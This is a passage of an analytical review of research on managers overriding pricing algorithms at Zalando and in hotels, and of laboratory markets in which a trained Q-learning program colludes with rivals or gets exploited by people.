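| Higher-ranked half | −32% | −54% to −11% |

The higher-ranked overrides raised profit on those products by about 47% compared with the program's own prices. The estimated gain from the better half was about four times the estimated loss from the worse half, although the actual loss may have been zero.

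A firm could use such a ranking to block the least promising overrides and allow the rest, but it is unclear how much the firm would gain. Blocking the lower-ranked half raised profit by 237% in the first experiment but had no clear effect in the second. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant result to the smaller sample, but even the top of the second experiment's confidence interval is far below 237%. The overrides also differed, cutting prices by about 26% in the first experiment and only 13% in the second.

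Huelden and colleagues suggest that good overrides work because the program's limits stop it from making drastic changes when its forecasts are uncertain, while a manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion can go beyond those limits. Huelden and colleagues attribute much of the harm from bad overrides to the uniform discounts. Prices varied more between countries when overrides were blocked, but the experiments did not test either explanation separately.

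Two weeks is also a short time in fashion retail. A blocked discount can leave stock that the shop has to clear later, and the experiments did not track stock for that long. They also provide no evidence about overrides that raise prices, or about how rival shops responded.

Huelden and colleagues also describe a field experiment in business-to-business sales by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023). Profits rose when salespeople received price recommendations from an algorithm that imitated their past pricing. The salespeople's judgement was apparently worth copying, though they did not always apply it consistently.

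### Hotel managers who leave prices alone

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels where an outside company's program recommends a price for each type of room and arrival date. The old price remains until a manager changes it, whereas at Zalando the program's price takes effect unless a manager stops it. The most common override at the hotels is therefore to do nothing, which has a similar effect to the device that repeats its last action when a message is lost.

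Managers changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommendation changed about four times as often. When they changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, or 95% of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10% of the current price. When they entered their own price, they moved it by an average of 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation.

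The copying rate overstates how often managers followed recommendations. Although 84% of price changes copied a recommendation, there were four new recommendations for every price change, so managers adopted only about one in five.

Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which changing a price takes the manager time and attention but requires no effort from the program. The company behind the program therefore wants more frequent changes than the manager does, and it can encourage them by exaggerating the program's recommendations. Using the model, they estimate that the company exaggerates by a factor of 1.2 on average, and by between 1.05 and 1.5 at individual hotels. If the program's information justified raising a price by €10, it would recommend raising it by €12. A manager who followed that recommendation would set the price €2 too high, while one who ignored it would leave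 the price €10 too low.

They then use the model to estimate what would happen if the program set the prices itself. Compared with never changing prices, the managers reduced the expected loss from mispricing by only 1% to 2%. The program would reduce it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often. The rest would come equally from removing the exaggeration and from processing information without effort.

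These gains are model estimates that depend on assumptions about what the managers knew and what the best prices were, since nobody randomly assigned hotels to full delegation. But the explanation also fits the Zalando results. Zalando's managers chose a small share of products to focus on, and many of their overrides helped. The hotel managers mostly overrode the program by leaving a price unattended, which uses none of their private knowledge.

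### An adviser that recommends collusion

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) measured how overrides affected prices across the market, which neither field study did. It reports a laboratory experiment with 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam.

Two sellers compete for 60 computerised customers, who each buy one unit from the seller with the lower price, as long as that price is no higher than 4. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5. If both charge 4, each earns 120 a round, but a seller who undercuts by charging 3 earns 180. Prices of 2 or below are competitive. After each round the market continues with probability 95%. Participants play five such markets, called repetitions here, with a new random pairing for each.

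They can use a Q-learner that trained against other programs and no longer learns. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4, or both charged 1, in the previous round. Otherwise it charges 1. Two copies therefore charge 4 in every round, and a price cut triggers a price war that ends once both sellers charge 1 in the same round.

The experiment had three treatments, with 100 participants in each:

- With no program available, participants set every price themselves.
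- Under full delegation, they decided at the start of each repetition whether the program would set all their prices.
- With recommendations, they decided at the start of each repetition whether to receive the program's advice, which they could override in any round.

Participants who could use the program learned that it was designed to maximise their profit, and saw how much its users had earned in earlier experiments. Everyone also practised against it for 15 rounds.

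| | No program | Full delegation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share who chose the program | – | 53% | 82% |
| Market price, first repetition | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Market price, fifth repetition | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Participants were much more willing to use the program when they could override it, though its use declined over time whether or not they could. By the fifth repetition, prices were higher without the program than in either treatment that offered it, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants without the program gradually learned to collude.

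### How overrides prolong a price war

When the program recommended the collusive price of 4, participants charged a different price between 21% and 50% of the time, depending on the repetition. These prices were on average 2.2 below the recommendation. When the program recommended a price of 1 as punishment, participants charged a higher price between 32% and 43% of the time.

Charging more than 1 sounds like a way to end a price war, but it prolongs it:

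1. Both sellers follow the program's advice and charge 4, until one of them charges 3.
2. The program now recommends 1 to both. One seller complies, but the other charges 4 in the hope of restoring the high price.
3. The sellers did not both charge 1, so the program recommends 1 again.

If the two sellers decided independently, these rates imply that both would follow a recommendation of 1 only 32% to 46% of the time. The program would then recommend punishment for two to three rounds on average, instead of one. The actual average was 1.9 rounds, but the longest price war lasted 21. Even after punishment ended, most participants did not follow the program's first recommendation to return to 4.

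Normann and colleagues see this as a kind of algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Participants still wanted the program's advice, but they rejected particular recommendations that seemed costly. A seller who charges 4 on the program's advice and gets undercut earns nothing in that round, so the advice looks like a mistake even if it is good in the long run.

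### Beating the program

Nobody could override the program under full delegation, but collusion failed there too because many participants chose not to delegate. After the first repetition, both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of markets, and only one did in about half.

Some of the people who kept control exploited the program by charging 3 when it charged 4, which won them every customer. In the next round the program punished them by charging 1, and they charged 1 too. It then returned to 4, and they undercut it again. Participants used this cycle in 44 of 127 mixed markets.

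| Behaviour towards the program | The person earns per round | The program's owner earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 120 | 120 |
| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 105 | 15 |

The cycle costs the person 15 a round and the program's owner 105. Participants had many chances to learn that cooperation paid better, so Normann and colleagues conclude that many of them wanted to outperform the other seller. Owners who faced the cycle earned an average of 21 a round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets, and these low earnings discouraged them from delegating again.

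A person who cooperates by always charging 4 earns more than one who alternates between 3 and 1, but has higher external regret. Always charging 4 has a regret of 60 a round, because charging 3 would have earned 180 if the program had never reacted. Alternating has none, because always charging 3 against the program's alternating prices would have earned 90 a round, less than the 105 that alternating earns. Alternating is therefore closer than steady cooperation to the no-regret pricing that Collina and colleagues assume when a person replaces a colluding agent.

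The program earns 15 a round against this cycle. Always charging 2 would have earned 60 a round against the same prices, so the program's regret is 45 a round. Because it no longer learns, this shortfall would last as long as the cycle did.

### Why Werner finds higher prices

Werner (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*. He uses the same market and the same trained program, but assigns the program to sellers himself. The 313 participants played online in 2021, in three repetitions of 25, 17 and 11 rounds. In mixed markets, they knew which sellers were programs. Each program's profit went to another participant who made no decisions, so that exploiting the program still hurt a person. For markets with only programs, Werner used 1,000 simulations.

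He finds that two programs charge much more than two people. A person and a program together charge about the same as two people. But the two studies largely agree when we compare the same kind of market. The sellers' profits in a round add up to 60 times the market price, so the average profits that Normann and colleagues report also give average prices:

| Market with two sellers | Werner | Normann and colleagues, full delegation |
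|---|---|---|
| Two programs | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| One program and one person | 2.61 | 2.54 |
| Two people who chose not to delegate | – | 1.68 |
| Two people with no program available | 2.48 | 2.77 |

(The last figure in the right-hand column comes from the treatment without a program.)

The conclusions differ mainly because Werner fixes the number of programs in each market, while Normann and colleagues let participants choose. If a quarter of markets have two programs, half have one and a quarter have none, the prices in the table average 2.69, close to the actual price of 2.7 in the fifth repetition. Programs collude when both sellers use them, but too few pairs of sellers did.

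The comparison also depends on how experienced the people are. In Werner's experiment, the price set by two people rose from 2.14 in the first repetition to 2.84 in the third, and his average of 2.48 covers all three repetitions. In the other experiment, people reached 3.1 after five repetitions. A program therefore has to reach a higher price to make a market of experienced sellers more collusive.

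Prices in the table were lowest when both people had declined to delegate. Normann and colleagues suggest that more competitive people may be more likely to decline. Some of those who declined also began by undercutting the other seller to test whether it was a program, and some may have become less cooperative after earlier cycles of undercutting. If competitive people tend to decline, that would also help explain why people who faced the program behaved differently in the two studies. In Werner's study, an estimated 61% of these people always cooperated by the last repetition and 29% used the cycle. In Normann and colleagues' study, only 27% of those who had declined to delegate cooperated consistently, while 35% used the cycle.

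Nobody in Werner's experiment could override a program's price, so it has no counterpart to the treatment with recommendations. Prices were lowest in the treatment with recommendations, even though both sellers received the program's advice in 62% to 72% of markets. The average price in those markets was about 2.3, compared with 4 when both sellers had handed control to the program.

### Three sellers

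Werner also ran markets with three sellers, where adding programs did not steadily raise prices.

| Programs among three sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 2.26 |

With one program, the two people had to coordinate both to keep the price at 4 and to end a price war once it started. They usually failed, and the price stayed near 1. But the evidence that one program lowers prices is fairly weak (p = 0.07).

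In a market with one person and two copies of the program, the person can restart collusion alone by charging 1. But the person can also earn more by exploiting the programs than by colluding, which was hard when the program had only one rival. Three sellers who share the market at a price of 4 earn 80 each, while a person who alternates between prices of 3 and 1 earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100.

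The program's rule also matters. Werner notes that Normann and Sternberg (2023) found higher prices when one of three sellers used a tit-for-tat program, which copied its rivals' behaviour. He suggests that how people respond to the program explains the difference.

Both laboratory studies use simple markets with a handful of prices, and participants earned only about €11 to €19. But a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Normann and colleagues, offers some support from a real market. It found higher margins when both stations in a local market used an algorithm, but when only one did, margins were similar to those under human pricing.

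*How Pricing Algorithms Are Changing the Competitive Landscape* (2026), a podcast from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an experiment on the interfaces of repricing tools. Warnings, preset strategies and AI recommendations influenced which pricing strategies people chose, and could lead to higher prices.

### What the program learns next

Huelden and colleagues measured how overrides affected the firm's profit, and Garcia and colleagues estimated the same effect with a model. Normann and colleagues measured profits and market prices when people could override a program, while Werner measured market prices without overrides. None of the four studies measured how overrides changed a program's later recommendations or tested a no-regret algorithm.

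In the two laboratory studies, the program had stopped learning before the participants arrived. Zalando's program does update its plans, but the experiments report only prices, sales, revenue and profit. The only sign of a reaction came when Huelden and colleagues blocked all overrides. Prices across the whole range fell by 0.3%, even though prices on the affected products rose. They believe the program lowered other prices to balance the overall price level, which could happen without it learning anything new about demand.

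CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy article, summarises a study by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang that does consider learning. According to the article, overrides change the demand signals a program uses to update its recommendations. At Zalando these signals could be misleading because managers often discount products that are selling worse than expected, so the effect of the discount is confounded with weak demand.

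Prices that people have altered can still be useful data if the firm also records the recommendations. In *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022) use hotel managers' delays in adopting recommended prices to estimate how bookings respond to prices. During a delay, the recommendation has changed but the price has not, so researchers can distinguish the two in the data.

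Zalando's method of blocking overrides at random could also measure their effect on learning. The group with overrides and the group without them would each need its own copy of the program, trained only on that group's sales. After a period, the firm would block overrides in both groups and compare the two programs' recommendations. The comparison might have to run for a long time. Measuring profit only on days with overrides would not be enough, because in the earlier example of hidden overrides nearly all the loss came on other days.
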